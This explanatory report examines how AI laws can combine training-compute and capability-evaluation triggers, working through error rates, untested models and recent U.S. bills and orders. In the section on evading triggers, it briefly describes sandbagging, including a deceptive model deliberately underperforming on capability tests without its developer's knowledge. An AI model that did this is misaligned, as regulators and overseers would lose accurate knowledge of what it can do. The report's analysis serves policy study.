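# Combining compute and capability triggers in AI regulation

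## What compute and capability triggers measure

Most proposals to regulate advanced artificial intelligence reserve their heavier duties, such as safety testing or reporting to an agency, for a small group of the most advanced models, often called frontier models. Such a law needs a trigger, which is the legal condition that subjects a model or its developer to the extra duties. Lawmakers have mostly based triggers on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and capability, which is what the model can do. A law can use either measure alone or combine them, and how it combines them affects which models it covers.

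### Training compute

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numerical settings that determine its output, as it works through data. The arithmetic this takes is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to measure speed. Legal thresholds apply to the total number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. Thresholds are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a one followed by 26 zeros.

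A developer can estimate this total before training starts in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, if a developer expects to run 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent of capacity for 60 days, the run will use about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is to calculate compute from the size of the model and its training data. For standard language models, engineers use the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens needs about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have to settle these quantities to plan the run, so they know early, within some margin of error, whether it will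 cross a threshold.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for what to include when counting compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They leave out trial runs and later stages such as fine-tuning. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a model can fall below a threshold on the narrower count but exceed it on the Act's. This difference matters more now that developers put a lot of computation into the later stages, which used to be tiny next to pre-training.

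The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses only training compute as its trigger. It defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so a model's capability does not affect whether the bill covers it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same threshold for a reporting rule, which President Trump revoked on taking office.

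The bill does not say how to count operations, and its definition of "computing power" adds to the ambiguity by including the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its final run and another 3 × 10^25 in abandoned trial runs could not tell from the text whether it had exceeded the threshold. The threshold is also hard to change, because the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution.

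Because developers can foresee how much compute they will use, the bill can apply early, to anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of such a system. A covered developer would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. No one could release a covered system, even as open source, without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day. The program would test for risks such as loss of control and weaponization by a foreign adversary. Although these duties largely concern capability, the trigger does not consider it, and test results would not change who is covered.

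The bill has not become law. It was still before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor, according to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) on the legislative blog Chemical Facility Security News. It will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, either in general or in a dangerous field. MMLU, a well-known general test, has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. To test cyberattack skills, evaluators might give a model flawed software and see whether it can break in. Evaluators want to find the most a model can do, and a model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to carry it out. In describing the work of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US standards agency NIST (2026) explained that developers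 therefore often give government evaluators versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

None of this testing can happen until there is a model, but developers can forecast some things beforehand. Scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's error in predicting unseen data, are regular enough that engineers can extrapolate from small training runs to large ones. Particular skills are harder to forecast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. They may be right, but such scoring is often what matters, since an attack on a computer system, for example, either works or fails.

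A regulator cannot fully test whether a model can write working attacks until training ends. Evaluators can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, but a checkpoint may well be weaker than the finished model. By the time a full test is possible, the developer has paid for the training, its staff may already be using the model, and someone could steal the weights.

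The American executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is the clearest example of a trigger built on capability. It gave the Treasury Secretary, the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates individual models as covered after consulting other officials. The order contains no FLOP figure, so even a small, cheap model is covered if its score is high enough. A model that is poor at hacking is not covered, however large it is and even if it could help design a pathogen.

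The duties behind this trigger are light. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and may help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that being labeled "isn't voluntary at all", since developers opt in only when they hand over access (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, by contrast, a developer can check the trigger for itself, apart from the gaps in counting, but cannot refuse the duties. A legislature could instead attach heavy duties to a capability test or voluntary ones to a FLOP count.

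A label can have consequences even without binding duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini judged that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for export controls, which the order does not address. That worry is realistic because in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

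### The classified benchmark since June 2026

According to The Next Web, the White House said it had completed the framework by the August deadline, but the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. On August 4, officials briefed a group of AI companies on a draft. According to Forlini, the administration had no plans to publish the draft, and it was unclear whether the text was final.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) described reports that the framework covers models that are closed-source, show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the last two terms were not clearly defined. The White House told major developers that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download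 and modify, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

If these accounts are right, the rule in practice no longer depends on capability alone, because open-weight models are exempt from review whatever their scores. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exclusion applies to the designation or only to the voluntary program that follows it. Either way, it leaves out models whose safeguards users can remove and that developers cannot recall. Nolan pointed to open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which continue to be nearly as capable as the leading American models.

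Later news coverage has been more about the NSA's desire for access than about the benchmark. In late August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the pre-release program was fully running. In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued over the secrecy, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government soon gave the group 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) called the disclosure "very" partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

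On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". This looks much less voluntary than the June order. But VandeHei does not connect those decisions with the June benchmark, and they could as easily have come from export powers or private pressure, so they are weak evidence of how the capability trigger works or whether officials are using it at all.

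### A proxy for a proxy

Legislators care about harm, which neither compute nor capability measures directly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Rules that rely on a chain of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a developer who wants to avoid duties can train a model to just under the threshold.

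Each link in the chain can lead the law to cover a model that does not pose the risk the law is aimed at (a false positive) or to miss one that does (a false negative). At the first link, two models trained with equal compute can differ in skill because one had better data or algorithms. At the second, two equally skilled models can differ in danger, depending on who can use them, what safeguards they have and how well the likely victims have defended themselves. Skill at finding software flaws helps the people who patch them as well as those who exploit them, which is why the June order provides for giving trusted partners early access to the models it singles out.

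A compute trigger on its own fails mainly because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research from before 2025, which estimated that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, three years bring four doublings, and a developer could match a model trained at a 10^26 FLOP threshold with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that by August 2026 researchers were increasingly worried about the hacking skills of cheaper, more efficient models. Training compute also leaves out inference-time computation, the work a model does while answering, even though a model given longer to work on a problem can often solve harder ones.

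Capability test results are noisy. On a test of 100 independent tasks with a legal threshold of 50 successes, a model whose true success rate is 45 percent will reach the threshold by chance about 18 percent of the time, and one whose true rate is 55 percent will miss it about 13 percent of the time. Adding tasks reduces these errors, but results also depend on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that evaluators allow, and developers can dispute each of these choices.

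Secrecy makes disputes harder to settle. Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the June order leaves "advanced cyber capabilities" undefined and promises developers their results only "as appropriate", which leaves them little means to contest a designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch mistakes, and proposed federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Those centers could check a classified test without publishing it. That seems a reasonable way to catch errors, but developers still would not know the threshold in advance. Public test results may also be getting scarcer. Senator Budd's office, in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

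### Four ways to join the measures

A FLOP count is available early and is fairly easy to verify, while a capability test measures something closer to the harm, so legislators and researchers have looked for ways to use both. An "either" trigger covers any model with high compute or high capability. A "both" trigger covers only models that meet the compute threshold and a second condition, such as capability. A third design uses compute to create a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that holds unless the developer proves otherwise. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has high capability if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A fourth design sets a compute floor below which models are not examined. Evaluators test every model above the floor, and the results determine how heavy its duties are.

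## How "either" and "both" change the errors a trigger makes

The choice between an "either" trigger and a "both" trigger affects only models that are above one of the law's two thresholds, compute or capability, and below the other. Each trigger covers a model above both thresholds, and neither covers a model below both.

| Model | "Either" trigger | "Both" trigger |
|---|---|---|
| High compute, high capability | Covered | Covered |
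| High compute, low capability | Covered | Not covered |
| Low compute, high capability | Covered | Not covered |
| Low compute, low capability | Not covered | Not covered |

A model can have high compute and low capability if its developer used poor data or an outdated method. The opposite can happen through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists distillation among several techniques that carry over much of a large model's behavior at a fraction of the cost. Finding out how often real models fall in the two middle rows requires data.

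California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, changed from an "or" trigger to an "and" trigger as legislators revised it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered models trained with less, if they used enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. This alternative extended the bill to efficient models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the alternative and required that a model both exceed the FLOP threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Because a model had to meet both conditions, adding the cost requirement could only narrow the bill.

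The table shows which models a law covers, but not whether it should cover them, because both measures are only proxies for danger. Counting a trigger's errors requires knowing how often each measure flags dangerous models and how often it flags harmless ones.

### The error rates

Medical statisticians have worked out the arithmetic for combining two tests for the same disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple rules. Under "believe the positive", a doctor diagnoses the disease if either test is positive, and under "believe the negative", only if both tests are positive. These rules work like "either" and "both" triggers respectively, with danger in place of disease.

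A measure's miss rate is the share of dangerous models that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that it flags anyway. An "either" trigger misses a dangerous model only if compute and capability both miss it. A "both" trigger wrongly covers a harmless model only if both raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, one can multiply the rates. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the formulas in terms of correct results. Restated for errors, with m1 and m2 as the miss rates of compute and capability, and f1 and f2 as their false-alarm rates, they are:

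- "Either" trigger: miss rate = m1 × m2, and false-alarm rate = f1 + f2 − f1 × f2.
- "Both" trigger: miss rate = m1 + m2 − m1 × m2, and false-alarm rate = f1 × f2.

An "either" trigger misses a dangerous model only when both measures miss it, so it misses fewer dangerous models than compute or capability would alone, but it raises more false alarms. A "both" trigger does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes better measures or more of them. For example, suppose a law used three independent measures, each of which missed 10 percent of dangerous models and flagged 10 percent of safe ones. If the law covered models flagged by at least two measures, both error rates would fall to 2.8 percent.

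Independence here means that, among dangerous models, a miss by the compute trigger doesn't change the chance that the capability test also misses, and that the same is true of false alarms among harmless models. The formulas can still hold when compute and capability rise together across models in general.

### An invented example

Suppose developers have released 40 dangerous models and 1,000 harmless ones. The compute threshold catches 75 percent of the dangerous models and falsely flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The capability test catches 90 percent and falsely flags 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

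Used alone, the compute test misses 10 of the 40 dangerous models and wrongly covers 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones. The capability test misses 4 and wrongly covers 100. If the two tests' errors are independent, an "either" trigger misses 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5 percent of the dangerous models, or 1 model. It correctly leaves out 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent of the harmless models and wrongly covers the other 145. A "both" trigger catches 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5 percent of the dangerous models, or 27, and misses 13. It wrongly covers 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent of the harmless models, or 5.

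| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered | Capability tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Capability alone | 4 | 100 | 1,040 |
| "Either" | 1 | 145 | 960 |
| "Both" | 13 | 5 | 80 |

The last column assumes that the regulator checks compute first, since that takes little effort. Under a "both" trigger, low-compute models are then exempt, and evaluators only need to test the 80 high-compute models (30 dangerous and 50 harmless). Under an "either" trigger, those 80 are already covered, but evaluators have to test the remaining 960. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in sequence gives the same error rates as running every test in every case. It only reduces the number of tests, and in this example it saves 12 times as many under "both" as under "either".

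Public health programs often work this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, explains that the second test can be expensive or laborious because only people who test positive on the first one need it. But these programs usually start with a test that catches nearly every case, and compute does not do that here. Under a "both" trigger, the 10 dangerous models with low compute never reach the evaluators, however good the capability test is. A lower compute threshold would send more of them to the evaluators, along with more harmless models.

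Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 25 to 1 in the example, so even a low false-alarm rate flags many harmless models. The "either" trigger covers 184 models, of which 39 (21 percent) are dangerous, while the "both" trigger covers 32, of which 27 (84 percent) are dangerous. For rare diseases, Böttcher and colleagues favor requiring two positive results in sequence, because this uses few tests and makes a positive diagnosis more trustworthy. Whether regulators should do the same depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one.

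If missing a dangerous model is R times as bad as covering a harmless one, each trigger can be scored as R times its misses plus its false positives, with lower scores being better. With the numbers above, the "both" trigger scores lowest when R is below about 10.6, the capability test alone when R is between 10.6 and 15, and the "either" trigger when R is above 15. Compute alone never scores lowest, but the calculation leaves out the cost of capability tests, which a compute trigger doesn't need.

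According to Maldonado, the laws aim to prevent mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, while covering too many models acts as a "compliance tax" on developers and makes an exceptional regime less targeted. R depends on how much the duties reduce the risk as well as on how bad a disaster would be, because most dangerous models would probably never cause a disaster even if the law missed them, and covering a model does not guarantee that it will do no harm. The severity of the possible disasters is therefore not enough to show that R is far above 15. R also falls as the duties get heavier, because each false positive then burdens developers more.

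### When compute and capability share blind spots

The figures for combined triggers change if the errors are not independent. Böttcher and colleagues use the Boole–Fréchet inequalities to find how far they can change. In the example, compute misses 10 dangerous models and the capability test misses 4. An "either" trigger misses only the models that both measures miss, which could be anywhere from none to all 4 of those the capability test misses. A "both" trigger misses every model that at least one measure misses, which is between 10 and 14.

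The two figures always add up to 14, so any overlap that makes an "either" trigger worse at catching dangerous models makes a "both" trigger better at it. The "either" trigger covers between 100 and 150 harmless models as false positives, and the "both" trigger covers between 0 and 50. These two figures always add up to 150.

"Either" and "both" triggers lose their benefit when the compute and capability measures err on the same models. People choose "either" because capability tests may catch dangerous models that compute misses. If all 4 of the dangerous models that the capability test misses also have low compute, adding compute catches no more dangerous models than the test alone, and may still add false positives. People choose "both" because they want a second check before they burden a developer. If the same harmless models set off both measures, the second check clears few of them,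 and the trigger could wrongly cover as many as 50 harmless models instead of 5.

Partial overlap is more likely than either extreme. Suppose the capability test catches 29 of the 30 dangerous models with high compute but only 7 of the 10 with low compute, instead of the 9 expected under independence. Its overall catch rate is still 90 percent, but the "either" trigger now misses 3 dangerous models and the "both" trigger misses 11. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives the general correction, which is to add a covariance term to the product. The miss rate of an "either" trigger becomes m1 × m2 + c, where c is positive if the measures tend to miss the same models. Here c is 0.05, which raises the miss rate from 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

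The independence assumption can fail badly in medicine. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 patients who had cancer. If the errors were independent, counting a positive result on either test should have caught 99 percent of cases. But the second test missed the same patient, so the two tests together still caught only 90 percent. Ten patients are too few to show how large the effect is in general, though it is plausible that when a tumor bleeds too little for one test to detect, a repeat test will often miss it too.

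Compute and a capability test are less alike than two runs of one test, but different tests can also share errors. Böttcher and colleagues compared nine Covid-19 antibody tests in pairs. Among people who had had the disease, a positive result on one test made a positive result on another about 40 percent more likely on average. If two tests each catch 60 percent of cases, this dependence raises the share that both miss from 16 percent, the figure for independent tests, to about 31 percent. Among people who had not had the disease, the results were close to independent. Dependence can therefore affect misses without affecting false alarms, so a regulator would have to check for it separately in each.

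Compute and capability triggers could both miss some dangerous models for the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that capabilities and risks increasingly come from a model's scaffolding, the software and hardware that developers build around it, and from the computing power used to run it. A small model may fall below the training compute threshold and also get a low score when evaluators test it on its own and give it little time. It may still become dangerous once someone connects it to tools and lets it work for hours.

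An "either" trigger that combines a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a hacking benchmark like the one in the June 2026 executive order could also miss specialized models. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less training compute than general-purpose models, so one of these tools could fall far below the compute threshold and also score poorly on the benchmark.

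Regulators can choose a test that catches the dangerous models that compute misses. In the example, if a test caught only 34 of the 40 dangerous models but those included all 10 with low compute, an "either" trigger would miss none. The original test has a higher catch rate overall, but with independent errors it would still leave some misses. For a "both" trigger, a narrow test of dangerous skills is likely to work better than a general one. General scores tend to rise with training compute, so a large but harmless model would often set off both measures.

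### Models that nobody has tested

No model has a test score when its training begins, and many small models may never get one, although the discussion so far has assumed that every model has one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that in-depth evaluations are expensive and slow, which is hard on small organizations and academics. For legal purposes, a model's capability can therefore be high, low or not yet tested.

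Compute alone can determine whether a trigger covers an untested model. An "either" trigger covers a high-compute model and a "both" trigger excludes a low-compute one, whatever the model would score on a capability test. A test is needed to decide whether "either" covers a low-compute model or "both" covers a high-compute one.

A statute needs a default for these undecided cases. Without one, the developer of a large untested model could argue that a "both" trigger does not apply because nobody has shown that the model is capable. The regulator could argue that the trigger applies until the developer shows otherwise. A court might take years to decide, and the model could be in use meanwhile.

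Chemicals law has used both defaults. Article 5 of REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, is titled *No data, no market* (2014) and bars companies from making or selling a substance they were required to register but did not. The United States did the opposite from 1976 to 2016, when a company could sell a new chemical after a 90-day review if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised no objection, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*. The company did not have to produce new safety data before applying, although the agency could demand some. The agency must now make an affirmative finding on a new chemical's safety before the chemical can go on the market, according to EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act*.

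For AI, the workable default for untested models depends on the trigger. If an "either" trigger covered every untested model, it would start by covering all 1,040 models in the example and would drop the 960 with low compute only as evaluators cleared them. If a "both" trigger left out every untested model, it would start by covering nothing and would miss all 40 dangerous models. It makes more sense for an "either" trigger to leave out untested low-compute models and for a "both" trigger to cover untested high-compute ones. Both laws would then start by covering the same 80 models above the compute threshold, and testing would add models under "either" and remove them under "both".

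Limited testing capacity also affects the two triggers differently. If evaluators can run only 80 tests a year, they can test every model that a "both" trigger requires in the first year. Under an "either" trigger, they could test only one in twelve of the low-compute models. If they picked these at random, they could expect to find less than one of the 10 dangerous low-compute models, and the law would miss about 9 dangerous models instead of 1. Regulators would do better if they picked models with many users or models that outside researchers had flagged. Still, an "either" trigger with few tests is not very different from a trigger based on compute alone.

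A law can also use a forecast in place of a missing score. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 did this by referring to the performance that "could reasonably be expected" from a given amount of compute, which a developer could try to estimate before training. But Heim and Koessler note that forecasters disagree a lot about capabilities, so two honest developers could apply the same wording to similar models and reach opposite conclusions.

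A low score may also become outdated. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest retesting models periodically, but not after every minor change. A statute could treat a model as untested again after a set period or a major upgrade, so that the default would apply again. Even a recent low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because evaluators can show that a model has a skill by getting it to use it, but cannot easily prove that it lacks one.

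### How developers could escape each trigger

Developers will respond to a law, so a trigger's error rates may change once the law passes. A developer that wants to escape an "either" trigger has to stay under both the compute line and the capability line. To escape a "both" trigger, it only has to stay under one, whichever is easier.

Staying under a compute threshold can be easy. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from April 2024, compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that get stricter as a bank gets larger. Banks still want to grow, so few will shrink to avoid the rules. Developers, by contrast, already want to cut their compute costs, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP needs to cut its compute by a sixth. If better algorithms keep doubling the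 value of compute every nine months, the developer could wait about ten weeks and then train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold.

Heim and Koessler are less worried about this. They argue that a developer who cuts compute while using the same algorithms also gets a weaker and less risky model, and they see better algorithms as ordinary progress, not evasion. They are right that the threshold is hard to evade with the algorithms available at any given time. But whatever the developer's motive, a "both" trigger leaves out a model trained efficiently enough to stay under the compute threshold. An "either" trigger still covers that model if it scores high enough on the capability test.

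The capability threshold may be even easier to evade. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that, if developers know which benchmark decides coverage, they could train a model to reach a particular score without changing what it can do. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and some worry that a deceptive model could do it without its developer's knowledge. A sandbagged score can exempt a model of any size under a "both" trigger, but under an "either" trigger it exempts only models that are also below the compute threshold.

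Suppose, in the invented example, that the developers of 10 of the 30 dangerous high-compute models find ways to train them below the threshold, and that the capability test works as well as before. The compute threshold then catches only 20 of the 40 dangerous models. If the two tests' errors are independent, the "both" trigger misses 22 dangerous models, up from 13, and the "either" trigger misses 2, up from 1.

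The default for untested models also affects whether developers want to be tested. If a "both" trigger covers large models until a test clears them, their developers have a reason to seek testing early, but also to hope for a low score. If an "either" trigger exempts small models until a test brings them in, their developers have a reason to avoid testing, because it can only add to their duties. A law with this kind of "either" trigger would probably need to let the regulator demand access to low-compute models, since the developers of the most capable ones would have the least reason to volunteer.

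## How often compute and capability disagree

Compute and capability rank models differently, partly because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The rankings also differ among models of the same age, because some uses of compute raise capability much more than others. If the rankings were identical, a legislature could set the two thresholds to match, and "either" and "both" triggers would cover the same models.

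### How fast the compute requirement falls

By the older estimate, better algorithms double the value of training compute every nine months, which is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Researchers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind first needed a measure of capability that works across many years. A single benchmark can't provide one, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The researchers pooled 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted these numbers so that σ(α(C − D)) came as close as possible to the actual scores. The function σ is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's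 difficulty should score 50 percent. Because many models share benchmarks, C is comparable even between models that never took the same test. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Ho and colleagues then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises for each unit increase in log F, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation shared a training recipe, and their estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

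This figure is based on little data. Each of the three Llama generations contributed only four models, and the generations gave yearly gains of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. After Ho and colleagues allowed for statistical error, the range ran from no gain to 50-fold. They distrusted the highest result but had no strong reason to drop it. They also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale, but lacked the data to check this at 10^25 FLOP.

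The uncertainty makes it hard to predict how long a threshold will stay useful. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute required falls 2.5-fold a year, developers could reach that capability with 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years. At sixfold a year it would take 15 months, and at 50-fold, seven months. Sixfold is a reasonable working figure, but writing it into a statute as an automatic adjustment would be unwise.

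### Reasoning training, distillation and inference

A regulator could account for steady efficiency gains by lowering the compute threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind argued in an essay that this is no longer enough. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since added reasoning training, a later stage in which a model practices on problems and learns from which attempts succeed. The model also learns to work through a problem at length before answering.

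The essay's main example is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, with less than 10 percent more compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch AI judges that spending that extra compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

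The scale that Ho and colleagues built gives a rough idea of how much a FLOP count misses here. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on it and o1 scores 2.28. With k at 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take about 20 times as much. The separate Llama estimates of k put the figure between 13 and 70 times. Nobody outside OpenAI has measured k for these two models, but even 13 times as much compute is far more than a 10 percent increase.

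Figures from Anthropic's chief science officer also suggest that compute and capability can disagree. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary of the post, *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), lists GPT-4o and o1 with the same loss, about 0.904, but with scores of 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Better data also lowers loss, so loss isn't a direct measure of compute, but it does track what pretraining achieved, and these models got much of their capability from something else.

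Compute triggers may detect reasoning training more easily as it grows. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for it was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A law that counts compute from every training stage would register a very large reasoning run. But it would still count a FLOP of reasoning training the same as a FLOP of pre-training, so it would underestimate the capability of models that use a larger share of their training compute on reasoning.

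Some compute is never counted. Under most rules, a distilled model's total includes only its own training compute, not that of the larger model it imitates. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Epoch AI found that current rules also leave out the compute used for reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning.

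Capability can also rise after training ends. OpenAI's o3 does substantially better when it can use tools, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to outside software. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons longer or makes many attempts. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration that nobody has measured. It matters for a trigger because its size depends on how much compute the user devotes to running the model, which a developer cannot report when training ends.

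Despite this, Epoch AI still considered compute a useful measure. In its 2025 essay, it expected the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, so that a threshold could still identify which ones deserve a closer look.

### Anthropic's figures and the 10^26 threshold

That expectation became harder to hold on December 4, 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan also said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Many used "considerably less" than 10^26, according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The same commenter reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so heavy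 reasoning training did not push these models over that threshold.

A 10^26 compute trigger applied to each model separately, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would miss most of the Claude models from 2026, and so would a "both" trigger with the same threshold. The highly capable models below 10^26 include some of the best in the world, not just small, distilled ones.

We can infer much less from the disclosure about a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a model can use well under 10^26 FLOP and still exceed 10^25. The disclosure also doesn't identify which models are above 10^26 and which are below. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that several versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0, fell below 10^26, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, exceeded it. If so, a 10^26 threshold still catches Anthropic's strongest models but misses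 the tier just below them. Kaplan's statement is equally consistent with a split that follows capability less closely.

Nesov's revision shows how outside estimates can go wrong. The earlier guess for Opus 4.x was about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches a model with 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 120 training tokens per parameter. The revised guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is active parameters and D is training tokens, then gives 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about a quarter of the earlier estimate and puts the model below the threshold. Outsiders infer both the parameter count and the token ratio from prices and hardware, so errors of this size are unsurprising.

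Even if Nesov is right about the top models, the threshold may not cover models that capable for long. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then have cut the compute needed for the same capability to about a third. If both guesses are right, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP.

### Projected and actual counts

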